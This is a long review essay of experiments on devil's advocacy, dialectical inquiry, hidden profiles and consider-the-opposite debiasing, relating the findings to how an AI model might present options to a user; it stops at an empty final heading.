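By the late 1980s, experiments had produced conflicting results. Schwenk tried to resolve the conflict with meta-analysis, which puts the results of different studies on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to larger or more precise studies. This can detect an effect that most of the individual studies were too small to establish. It also avoids the common mistake of counting each non-significant result as evidence that a method doesn't work.

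Schwenk's (1989) *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies. According to Simko, it found that neither method was better than the other at introducing conflict into strategic decisions. Because of this, Simko dropped devil's advocacy from his own experiments and concentrated on improving dialectical inquiry.

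*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), a second meta-analysis by Schwenk, added a comparison with the expert approach. Devil's advocacy was better than the expert approach in general. Dialectical inquiry had no demonstrated advantage over the expert approach on ill-structured tasks, and neither conflict method was yet shown to be better than the other. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite the meta-analysis as finding that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

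Devil's advocacy has a demonstrated advantage over the expert approach and dialectical inquiry does not, but this doesn't show that devil's advocacy beats dialectical inquiry. Dialectical inquiry may still have an advantage that the comparisons were too imprecise to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that devil's advocacy raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations over the expert approach, dialectical inquiry raises them by 0.2, and every comparison has a margin of error of 0.3. Only the advantage of devil's advocacy over the expert approach is then clearly above zero. The 0.2 advantage of dialectical inquiry and the 0.2 gap between the two methods are both within the margin of error. More data could show that dialectical inquiry works slightly less well than devil's advocacy, just as well, or not at all.

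The strongest of these findings supports having an assistant recommend an option and also present the case against it. The evidence for replacing a single plan with two rival plans is weaker.

Fjermestad reviewed the wider literature thirty years later and found that the field cases favoured dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The results also depended on whether participation was active, with people helping to develop and argue the plans, or passive, with people receiving finished reports. Fjermestad adds that management and leadership were clearly present in the field studies but missing from the experiments, where most participants were students.

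Those differences and the ones Chanin pointed out tend to occur together, so we can't tell which of them explains the split. The participants in the United Way study were professional planners, and dialectical inquiry still did badly. This suggests that expertise alone probably doesn't explain the split, although the study had only eight people per condition.

### Did the experiments test dialectical inquiry fairly?

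Mason and Mitroff did not accept that the laboratory experiments had tested their method. They held that a true dialectic requires two or more groups to examine and formulate a problem together from markedly different points of view. Mitroff objected to "naive subjects" with no interest in the outcome, and said the purpose of the debate was to discover options nobody had thought of. A cue-prediction task doesn't allow this, because the student can give more or less weight to a company's debt but can't decide that predicting price/earnings ratios is the wrong problem.

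Cosier replied that complicated real settings don't exempt a field from controlled study, and asked where medicine would be if researchers had dismissed all work that did not involve real subjects in real settings. The comparison is good up to a point. Medical researchers do learn from simplified experiments, but they also check that the experiment tests the treatment doctors will give, because they can learn little about a whole treatment from a trial of half of it, even a perfectly controlled one.

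Chanin and Shapiro thought that the experiments by Cosier and Schwenk had left criticism out of dialectical inquiry. The devil's advocacy group read one plan with criticism of it, while the dialectical inquiry group read two plans with no criticism of either. In a real debate each side would attack the other's plan, so both methods should have included criticism. On this view, the combined format that Schwenk tested in 1982 was a more faithful version of dialectical inquiry, and its good result counts in the method's favour.

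Schweiger and Finger (1984) raised a different problem in this debate, where many of the studies used cue-prediction tasks. Their own results indicated that the order of presentation might affect how well people did. Someone who reads a plan and then a counterplan may give the counterplan extra weight because it came last, or may settle on the plan and treat the counterplan as an afterthought. A difference between formats could then be partly due to what people had read most recently. They seriously questioned how researchers had put both methods into practice, so their criticism casts doubt on the successes of devil's advocacy as well as the failures of dialectical inquiry.

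Experimenters can control for order effects fairly easily when there are two full plans, by having half of the participants read them in reverse order. This is harder with a critique, which makes little sense before the plan it criticises. An assistant that lists options also faces order effects, because one option has to come first. Shuffling the order for each user would not remove the effect for any one person, but it would stop the effect from favouring the same option every time.

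Simko shares Churchman's worry that two plans leave out other serious options and thinks experimenters made this worse by having the counterplan merely negate the original plan's assumptions. Simko also doubts that managers would willingly attack a plan their superiors seem to like, which is a problem for devil's advocacy too. An AI assistant has no career to protect, but it may still criticise a plan too mildly when its user obviously favours it.

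The objection to cue-prediction tasks is strong, but it doesn't explain all of the unfavourable evidence. The United Way planners and Schwenk's participants worked on open-ended cases, and dialectical inquiry did not do well there either. In those studies, as in the prediction tasks, people read the reports alone. The lack of debate is therefore a more promising explanation than the type of problem, at least for the results that favour devil's advocacy.

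The experiments left out the debate, which matters if they are meant to test whether a board of directors should hold a structured one. But they are quite realistic tests of what happens when one person reads advice that somebody else has prepared. A person who types a question into an assistant and reads the reply is closer to Schwenk's participants than to the executives at RMK. The main difference from Schwenk's participants is that the user can ask follow-up questions, such as what would happen if orders doubled, and so take a more active part than someone reading a printed report.

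Dialectical inquiry may also work better when people argue with one another. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk write that past research had shown that groups perform better with either technique than with expert-based approaches. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis could not establish this advantage for dialectical inquiry on ill-structured tasks.

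## Experiments with groups that argue before deciding

Most of the experiments that favoured devil's advocacy had people read reports alone, which left out the debate that Mason and Mitroff considered essential. In the 1980s other researchers restored it by having group members argue with one another before deciding. They usually compared the two conflict methods with the consensus approach, in which members discuss a case freely until all of them accept a decision, with nobody assigned to criticise it. This changes the question a little, because a group seeking consensus, unlike people reading an expert's report, starts without a recommendation to resist. Its main danger is settling on an answer too early.

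### Conflict methods against consensus

Later researchers kept returning to *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision-Making*, a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan. MBA students analysed a business case in groups that used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. According to Simko, in the dialectical inquiry used in this line of experiments, a subgroup received a plan and its underlying assumptions, then had to negate those assumptions and build a counterplan.

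Judges who taught or researched management rated both the final recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The assumptions matter because a group that reaches a sensible recommendation for bad reasons will be unprepared when circumstances change. Both conflict methods produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was more effective than devil's advocacy at revealing assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more willing to accept their group's decision.

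Dialectical inquiry did much better here than in most of the solitary experiments, which fits the suspicion that it needs a debate. But the conflict may not have caused the improvement. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that these techniques also structure the discussion, and that the structure may be what helps. According to Fjermestad's 2019 review, when groups seek consensus without a procedure, members tend to take part unequally, choose before exploring alternatives, and fail to examine ideas critically. Splitting a group in two and making each half prepare something could reduce the first two problems even if the halves agreed. To isolate the effect of conflict, researchers would need a comparison group that follows an equally demanding procedure without opposition.

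A follow-up tested whether the result depended on using students. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers involved in strategic planning, who used the methods more than once. The conflict groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups. Their members reported rethinking their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted the group's decision less. Experience with the methods improved both the decisions and people's reactions, and cut the time they needed. Some of the discomfort may therefore fade with practice.

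Among these managers, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did not differ. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) reports an experiment with 25 groups. Devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry groups, the opposite of the 1986 result, but took longer to write their plans. Since these results are inconsistent, any difference between the two methods is probably small or depends on details of the task. Stone and colleagues also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many sides of a problem they tend to see. Devil's advocacy groups whose members scored low on it produced worse recommendations than the other groups. A critique shows that a plan is weak but doesn't provide a better one, and some readers may not be able to find one themselves.

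Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, tried to explain why conflict helped by comparing each group's work with that of its members. Groups that used either conflict method did better than their average member, while the consensus groups did not do significantly better. Both kinds of conflict group also made better recommendations than their best member, and the dialectical inquiry groups produced better assumptions as well. Beating the best member is hard. If four people are equally able and their scores differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation above their mean, so a group can score below its best member without having wasted anyone's talent. Groups that did better than their best member probably found something while arguing that no member had thought of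 beforehand.

These results are encouraging for someone who decides alone with an assistant, but they also call for caution. The groups improved by making better use of several people's abilities, while the bicycle maker's owner has only their own judgment and whatever the assistant can add.

### Business games and computer-mediated groups

*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) followed the 1986 design but replaced the written case with the Executive Game, a computer simulation of competing firms. Sixteen groups of four students played over a semester, and eight groups of four managers played in a single day. Each group used dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus or no set method. The dialectical inquiry groups spent significantly more on factories and on research and development than the other groups.

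Chanin and Simko took the extra spending as a sign of better long-term planning. But a firm can build too many factories, so the amount it spends doesn't show whether the investment was wise. The participants' reactions contradicted the 1986 findings. People were more satisfied with both conflict methods than with consensus, and most satisfied with dialectical inquiry, whose structured debate they apparently found exhilarating. With only four student groups and two manager groups per method, a couple of lively teams could have produced this result, but it still suggests that people don't always dislike conflict methods.

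Simko's dissertation a year later used the same game with undergraduates, graduate students and managers, and measured return on investment among other outcomes. Dialectical inquiry outperformed consensus, and so did Simko's own variant, dialectical exchange, in which subgroups swap plans and each argues for the other's. Dialectical exchange performed about as well as ordinary dialectical inquiry, but members perceived significantly less conflict. If that result is right, groups can get the benefit of opposed arguments with much less conflict. An assistant that sets out the case for Aldine and then the case for Brook does something similar, since it has no plan of its own to defend.

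Typed discussion is closer to using an assistant than a meeting is. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) compared groups that met in person with groups that communicated by computer. Each group received the devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or expert treatment, and there was no consensus condition. Devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations than the dialectical inquiry or expert groups. Because dialectical inquiry did relatively badly even in groups, working alone can't fully explain its poor results in earlier experiments. The computer groups considered more alternatives than the in-person groups and liked the process better, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

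Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, compared dialectical inquiry with consensus among people who communicated only by computer. The effectiveness of the decisions did not differ between the two methods. Members of the dialectical inquiry groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply, while members of the consensus groups were more willing to accept the decision and to work together again. People's sense that they have been thorough, like their sense that they have received useful advice, is evidently a poor guide to whether a format has improved their decisions.

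Robertson (2002), in *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies*, also found no significant differences in decision quality or in commitment to the decisions. This is weak evidence against the conflict methods, because the 72 undergraduates formed only twelve groups, four per method. With so few groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 standard deviations or more.

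Several of these studies found lower satisfaction, which combines at least two reactions that may not carry over equally to an AI assistant. Members of a group may not want to work again with colleagues who have spent an hour attacking their plan. Simko adds that students asked about working together again may be rating one another as classmates, or even rating the course. A user has less reason to resent software for raising objections. The other reaction, lower acceptance of the decision, seems more likely to carry over, because an owner who has read a good case for Brook may be less happy to sign with Aldine. That doubt is accurate if the two suppliers were nearly equal, but it does harm if it makes the owner abandon a sound contract halfway through.

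### Facts that only one person knows

People can dispute judges' ratings of which plan is better. Psychologists avoid this problem with a task called a hidden profile, which has a correct answer that no group member can identify from their own information alone.

Suppose three people at the bicycle firm meet to choose a supplier. All of them know that Aldine is cheap and offers a long guarantee, and that Brook wants payment in advance. Only the mechanic knows that Aldine's rims crack and that Brook's hubs last for years. Only the bookkeeper knows that Aldine sends wrong invoices and that Brook pays refunds quickly. Only the salesperson knows that customers distrust Aldine's name and like Brook's. Each person knows two points for Aldine and one against, but only one point for Brook and one against. If every point counts equally, all three would vote for Aldine at the start of the meeting.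 Together, though, they know two points for Aldine and three against, and three for Brook and one against, so Brook is clearly the better choice.

Garold Stasser and William Titus first ran such an experiment in 1985, according to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best option, but only 18% did when the information formed a hidden profile. Groups tend to bargain over the preferences they arrive with. Even when they discuss the facts, they mention those everyone knows more often than those only one person knows, and each speaker favours points that support their own preference.

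In the 2006 experiment, groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates, each described by ten attributes. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student's description showed only three good and three bad attributes for C, and four good and two bad for each rival. In trials of the material, 87% of people who saw all the attributes chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw one of the partial descriptions.

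The students studied their descriptions, stated a preference and handed the sheets back. The researchers used those preferences to form groups that agreed or disagreed. They told every group that its members held different information and that one candidate was clearly the best, and they required a unanimous decision. The results for the 135 groups in the analysis were:

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
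|---|---|
| All three members preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but none preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three members had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. They also returned more often to facts that had been new to the others. As a result, they talked more about C, whom nobody had favoured, and this statistically accounted for their greater success. One group that agreed compared preferences and announced its choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups with two opinions succeeded as often as groups with three.

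The evidence is weakest for the benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the right answer, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it, although in most of their groups the members' preferences did not match the intended pattern of disagreement. The benefit of having one member who favoured C is much larger, but the researchers couldn't assign those members entirely at random, and students who picked C from misleading information may have been unusual in other ways too.

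For an AI assistant, the row for full information may matter most. Those groups didn't need disagreement to choose correctly, because they had the facts. When a user lacks facts that the assistant has, the assistant can supply them in a plain list of pros and cons or in a thoroughly explained recommendation. It is harder when the user knows something the assistant doesn't, as the mechanic knows about the cracked rims. An assistant that recommends Aldine on the known facts may end the conversation before the mechanic mentions the rims, much as early agreement ended discussion in the groups. A case for Brook might prompt the mechanic to bring them up. This extrapolates from conversations between people who could all contribute facts.

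The large gap between 26% and 62% also suggests that it matters which options an assistant includes. A debate between two poor suppliers may get people thinking, but they are far more likely to choose the best supplier if somebody argues for it.

### Critics who are playing a role

The students who disagreed about the pilots actually preferred different candidates. A devil's advocate may not believe the criticism, and the rest of the group usually knows it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolated this difference. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of these supposed participants agreed with the real one that compensation should be low. In the conditions with dissent, another argued for a high sum. Some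 participants believed that this was the dissenter's true opinion, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts, and coders separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) cites an earlier comparison of sincere dissent and devil's advocacy, which indicated that the devil's advocate mostly led people to bolster their original view instead of exploring new ones. Nemeth and colleagues then measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people came up with when faced with a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the position they argued, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter was more effective than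 all three.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, but that people can't argue with someone who is pretending. It is also rational to discount a role-player's objection. Suppose a colleague objects to 80% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Their objection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by four, before anyone has considered the reasons. An objection from a critic whose job is to object to every plan leaves those odds unchanged, and only the content of the criticism can shift them.

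This can't fully explain the result, however. The devil's advocate who was known to agree with the assigned position gave people the same evidence of real disagreement as the sincere dissenter, but still had less effect. Assigning the role apparently weakened the criticism even when the critic believed it.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* measured people's solutions, but a critic can also help by changing what information a group looks for. Groups usually look for information that supports the option they already favour. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The participants worked in groups of three that either agreed or had a dissenting minority, and some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate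 at preventing a one-sided search, partly because of its effect on the group's confidence. The experiment did not hold the arguments constant, so real dissenters may have done better both because others took them seriously and because they had better reasons.

An AI critic resembles the devil's advocate in these experiments. If the owner asks for the case against Aldine, the assistant will produce one as readily as it would against Brook. The owner may then treat the objections as an exercise and become more attached to Aldine. An assistant that objected only to plans it disagreed with would give the owner more reason to take its objections seriously, but they would also reveal its verdict.

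Role-played criticism still has some effect. In the experiments with students and managers, groups that researchers told to use a conflict method made better decisions than consensus groups. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) gave teams a task in which each member held a critical clue. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the task freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which the researchers warn could make a good decision harder to carry out. They add that the benefit might shrink on harder versions of the task, where more of the information members start with favors a wrong answer.

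Assigned criticism may also work best when it accompanies real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups that both disagreed at the outset and used a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice. An assistant's objections might similarly help a couple who already disagree about buying a house more than a couple who both love it.

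These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. A devil's advocate is worse than a sincere dissenter but often better than no critic. A company choosing a supplier should therefore invite the manager who actually prefers Brook before it assigns someone to argue Brook's case. A person deciding alone usually has no such colleague, so the comparison with no critic is more relevant. An assistant that sets out both cases without taking a side is unlike either kind of dissenter, because it neither opposes anything nor pretends to. Experiments with human critics can't settle whether readers would discount its arguments as participants discounted the devil's advocate's.

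## Debiasing experiments on considering the opposite

One problem with the devil's advocate in the group experiments was that everyone knew the critic was playing a role. Debiasing experiments instead tell people to argue against their own first judgment, an instruction known as "consider the opposite".

The instruction to consider the opposite is meant to counter a habit of memory. Someone who wonders whether Aldine is the better supplier tends to test the idea that it is, and so remembers its low price and its punctual deliveries last spring. They may also know that Aldine was late twice in the autumn, but nothing prompts them to recall it. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues argue in *Selective hypothesis testing* that this one-sided testing may underlie many biases that psychologists had studied separately. They add that it is often efficient and leads to satisfactory judgments. If this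 account is right, telling people to try harder will do little, because they will look harder for the same kind of evidence.

### Contrary reasons and confidence

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, the volunteers simply chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right. For another ten, they first filled in a grid with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each reason. The grid looks much like a list of pros and cons from an assistant, except that the person had to write it. The results for the 68 people in the analysis were:

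| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

On the ordinary questions, the volunteers' Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Listing reasons improved the Brier score and reduced overconfidence significantly, but the rise in correct answers was not significant. The volunteers mainly became more realistic about what they knew. That can still change a decision. For example, an owner who is 70% sure of Aldine instead of 90% might sign the same contract but ask for the option to end it after six months.

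In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people had already thought of it. Writing a contrary reason improved calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right. Writing one of each produced no significant improvement, and Koriat and colleagues noticed that the contrary reasons in this group often just qualified the supporting ones, as in "it's cheap, though perhaps not the very cheapest". They then asked 44 more people for a reason favouring each answer before they chose, and calibration still didn't improve. Searching thoroughly for contrary reasons seems to help, but adding a token drawback doesn't, which is a bad sign for assistants that give each option one pro and one con.

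Even the full grid didn't lead people to weigh both sides. Their confidence in an answer correlated strongly (0.66) with how strong they thought their first reason for it was, but not at all with the strength of their first reason against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write contrary reasons lowered confidence generally, while people still relied on the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. If readers of an assistant's list behave the same way, a trivial objection may lower their confidence about as much as a fatal one.

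Weighing the evidence on both sides may also not be enough. *Reasons for Confidence* attributes overconfidence to people neglecting contrary evidence they have, and *Known Unknowns* (2015) adds that they also neglect evidence they don't have. Asking people to list what they didn't know reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative. For the bicycle maker, the most useful line in an assistant's reply might be that nobody has checked how often Aldine's factory has had to stop work, rather than any pro or con.

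### Judging evidence fairly

People asked for contrary reasons may simply try harder or guess what the experimenter wants to see. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) dealt with this by comparing that instruction with a request to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which hints at the desired result even more openly.

The two experiments had 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study that contradicts their view than in one that supports it. To counter this, some participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The other experiment examined the questions people ask to judge a stranger's personality. To find out whether someone is an extravert, people tend to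 ask about parties rather than quiet evenings, so the answers make almost anyone look extraverted. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than asking people to be fair did, because it gave them something specific to do, whereas most people who judge unfairly already believe they are being fair.

### Anchors

An anchor is a number that people consider before making an estimate and that pulls the estimate towards it. Warnings and prizes for accuracy have generally failed to remove the effect. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) explains it by the same selective search. A mechanic who hears that a car might be worth 5,000 marks checks whether that could be true, which brings the car's good points to mind. Those points then shape the mechanic's own estimate.

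They tested this on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter drove up in a dented ten-year-old Opel and asked what it was worth, telling some experts that he thought about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000. Half then gave an estimate straight away. The others first heard that a friend of his thought this price was too high or too low, and had to give arguments against the experimenter's price.

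| Price the customer mentioned | Estimate given straight away | Estimate after arguing against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Arguing against the price reduced the gap by two thirds among people who knew the trade and had the car in front of them. The evidence is only moderately strong because each cell had only fifteen experts. The experts who gave counterarguments had also heard the friend's opinion, and some may have moved towards it instead of being persuaded by their own reasons. The experiment therefore resembles an assistant that disagrees with the user and then asks the user why it might be right.

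In a second study, which didn't involve a friend, 31 students estimated the chances of two German political events after seeing a supposedly random anchor of 20% or 80%. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen. The difference between the estimates given after the high and low anchors remained about the same.

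This suggests that listing counterarguments adds weight to one side rather than making people more careful in general, so it improves a judgment only if that judgment had leaned too far the other way. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that people who correct for an influence that never affected them may distort an accurate judgment. The break-even condition for withholding a recommendation has the same form, since the gain depends on how often the first answer is wrong.

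### Whether the alternative has to be the opposite

Most choices have more than two options, so "the opposite" of signing with Aldine could be signing with Brook, using both or making the wheels in-house. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested whether it matters which alternative a person considers. It relied on the known effect that people who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely.

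In the first experiment, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and estimated how riskiness relates to success in the job. Students who had explained nothing put the correlation at 0.32 on average. Those who had explained why risk-takers might do well put it at 0.65, and those who had explained why risk-takers might do badly put it at −0.17. Students who also explained a second possibility gave average estimates between 0.26 and 0.33, close to that of the students who had explained nothing. This held whether the second possibility was the opposite relationship or no relationship.

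In a second experiment, about a football match, students who explained a convincing win by one team were no longer biased towards it after they also explained a *narrow* win by the same team, even though they still remembered more facts in its favour. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation reduces bias by making people realise that the outcome is less predictable than they had thought, after which they consider other possibilities unprompted.

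There was a limit, which they found by asking 115 baseball enthusiasts how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their division in 1993:

| What participants explained first | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Cardinals | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a win by the Cubs | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
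| An Expos win, then a win by the Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win, and explaining how they might win barely reduced the bias. A weak alternative can even make the favourite look stronger by contrast. An assistant that presents Aldine alongside a supplier nobody would choose gives the owner no real alternative, and may leave the owner more confident in Aldine than before.

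In these experiments, explaining a second outcome undid a bias that the researchers had just created. People who explained two outcomes gave about the same estimates as people who explained none, so the method returned people to their starting point but was not shown to improve on it. However, an assistant's recommendation with one-sided reasons is rather like the first explanation, and a plausible second option might undo some of its influence.

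### When looking for more reasons backfires

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), reported that listing ten contrary reasons worked less well against hindsight bias than listing two. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was predictable. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, learned who had won, and listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

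In the first experiment, 56 students estimated the chance that the other side could have won. Those who had listed two ways this could have happened gave an average estimate of 45%, and those asked for ten gave 24%, although they had produced nearly seven on average. Students who didn't know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance. In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the actual result was. The average was 48% among those who didn't know the outcome, 58% among those who knew it and listed nothing, 54% after two thoughts and 68% after ten.

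Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. A person who struggles to find a seventh way for the Gurkhas to win concludes that there can't be many, and becomes surer that they were bound to lose. *When Debiasing Backfires* therefore implies that the advice may harm the people who follow it most conscientiously. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a 2003 paper by Sanna and Schwarz, reports that the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

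There are good reasons not to build on this result. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after another psychologist found statistical patterns in his work that looked too good to be true. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports the retraction of a paper on the same subject, the feeling of ease in judgments of the past. The 2002 paper has not been retracted. But in Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), Ulrich Schimmack examined nine effects from Sanna's unretracted studies of this kind, including both of these experiments, and found that all nine exceeded one standard deviation. Other researchers' effects were much smaller, and Schimmack calculated that chance was very unlikely to explain the difference. Schwarz replied that he had not been present when the experiments were run but saw no reason why the pattern wouldn't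 replicate, since many other studies had found it.

Support from those other studies has weakened. In the classic demonstration, people recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, and those asked for twelve rated themselves less assertive. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled studies of this kind and, according to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), estimated a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations after correcting for unpublished results. But according to the same article, the effect did not appear in a large national sample. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* describes a failed attempt to repeat the original demonstration with 661 people. In three further studies, the number of reasons or memories that eyewitnesses had to produce did not affect their confidence.

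Recent attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) repeated an experiment with 431 Brazilians from the 1975 paper that supplied the Gurkha story, and found no significant difference in the main comparison. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect in a larger replication in 2021. The backfire remains possible, but the evidence is too mixed to justify designing an assistant around it.

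### Averaging two of one's own estimates

When the judgment is a number, a person need not choose between the first idea and its opposite. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), proposed "dialectical bootstrapping", in which a person makes a second estimate on different assumptions and averages it with the first:

1. Make an estimate.
2. Assume that it is wrong, and think of reasons why it might be.
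3. Work out whether those reasons make it too high or too low.
4. Make a new estimate from this second point of view, and average the two.

Suppose the bicycle maker will need 2,000 wheels next year. The owner remembers last spring's rush and estimates 2,600, which is 600 too many. The owner then assumes this estimate is wrong, and remembers that a rival shop is opening nearby and that the rush followed a newspaper article that won't be repeated. The second estimate is 1,700. The average of the two is 2,150, which is 150 too many.

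The second estimate can be much worse than the first and still help. If it were 500, the average would be 1,550, and the error would fall from 600 to 450. When the first estimate is too high by an amount *e*, averaging reduces the error if the second estimate is below the first and less than 3*e* below the truth. Here, that means between 200 and 2,600. The range shrinks as the first estimate improves. An owner who had started at 2,050 would gain only if the second estimate fell between 1,850 and 2,050. A second estimate of 1,700 would increase the error.

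Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on the dates of historical events. Averaging two estimates helped more when people had considered why their first might be wrong than when they had simply guessed again, because a second guess made in the same way tends to repeat the first one's error. The gain was only a few per cent, and averaging with a different person's estimate helped more. White and Antonakis questioned in 2013 whether the advantage held under other measures of accuracy, and Herzog and Hertwig defended it. In a series of large preregistered experiments, reported in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) had people make the second estimate as if they were someone they often disagree with. Averaging it with the first worked better than averaging two ordinary guesses.

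The method is less useful for choosing between separate options. The owner can average two estimates and order 2,150 wheels, but can't average Aldine and Brook to decide which to sign with.

### The intelligence analyst's matrix

For decades, intelligence agencies have taught a more elaborate version of considering the opposite. Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, and sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence *against* it. Of the methods people carry out themselves, this one most resembles an assistant's table of options and arguments.

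Tests of the method have been disappointing. Lehner and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that the matrix reduced bias only among people without professional experience in intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts newly trained in the method with others from the same cohort who used no set method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate in their conclusions. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the method or not. Those assigned to use it skipped some steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested 227 participants with evidence of varying reliability and found that the method had no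 advantage over using no technique.

One weakness may be the scoring. Suppose four independent facts are each possible under two explanations but three times as likely under the first. An analyst who marks them all "consistent" with both will see a tie, although together they favour the first explanation by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. An assistant's table of pros and cons has the same defect if it doesn't show how much each entry should count. Setting out every option beside every piece of evidence evidently doesn't ensure that people combine the evidence well, even if they are professionals trained to do it.

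### When a machine supplies the reasons

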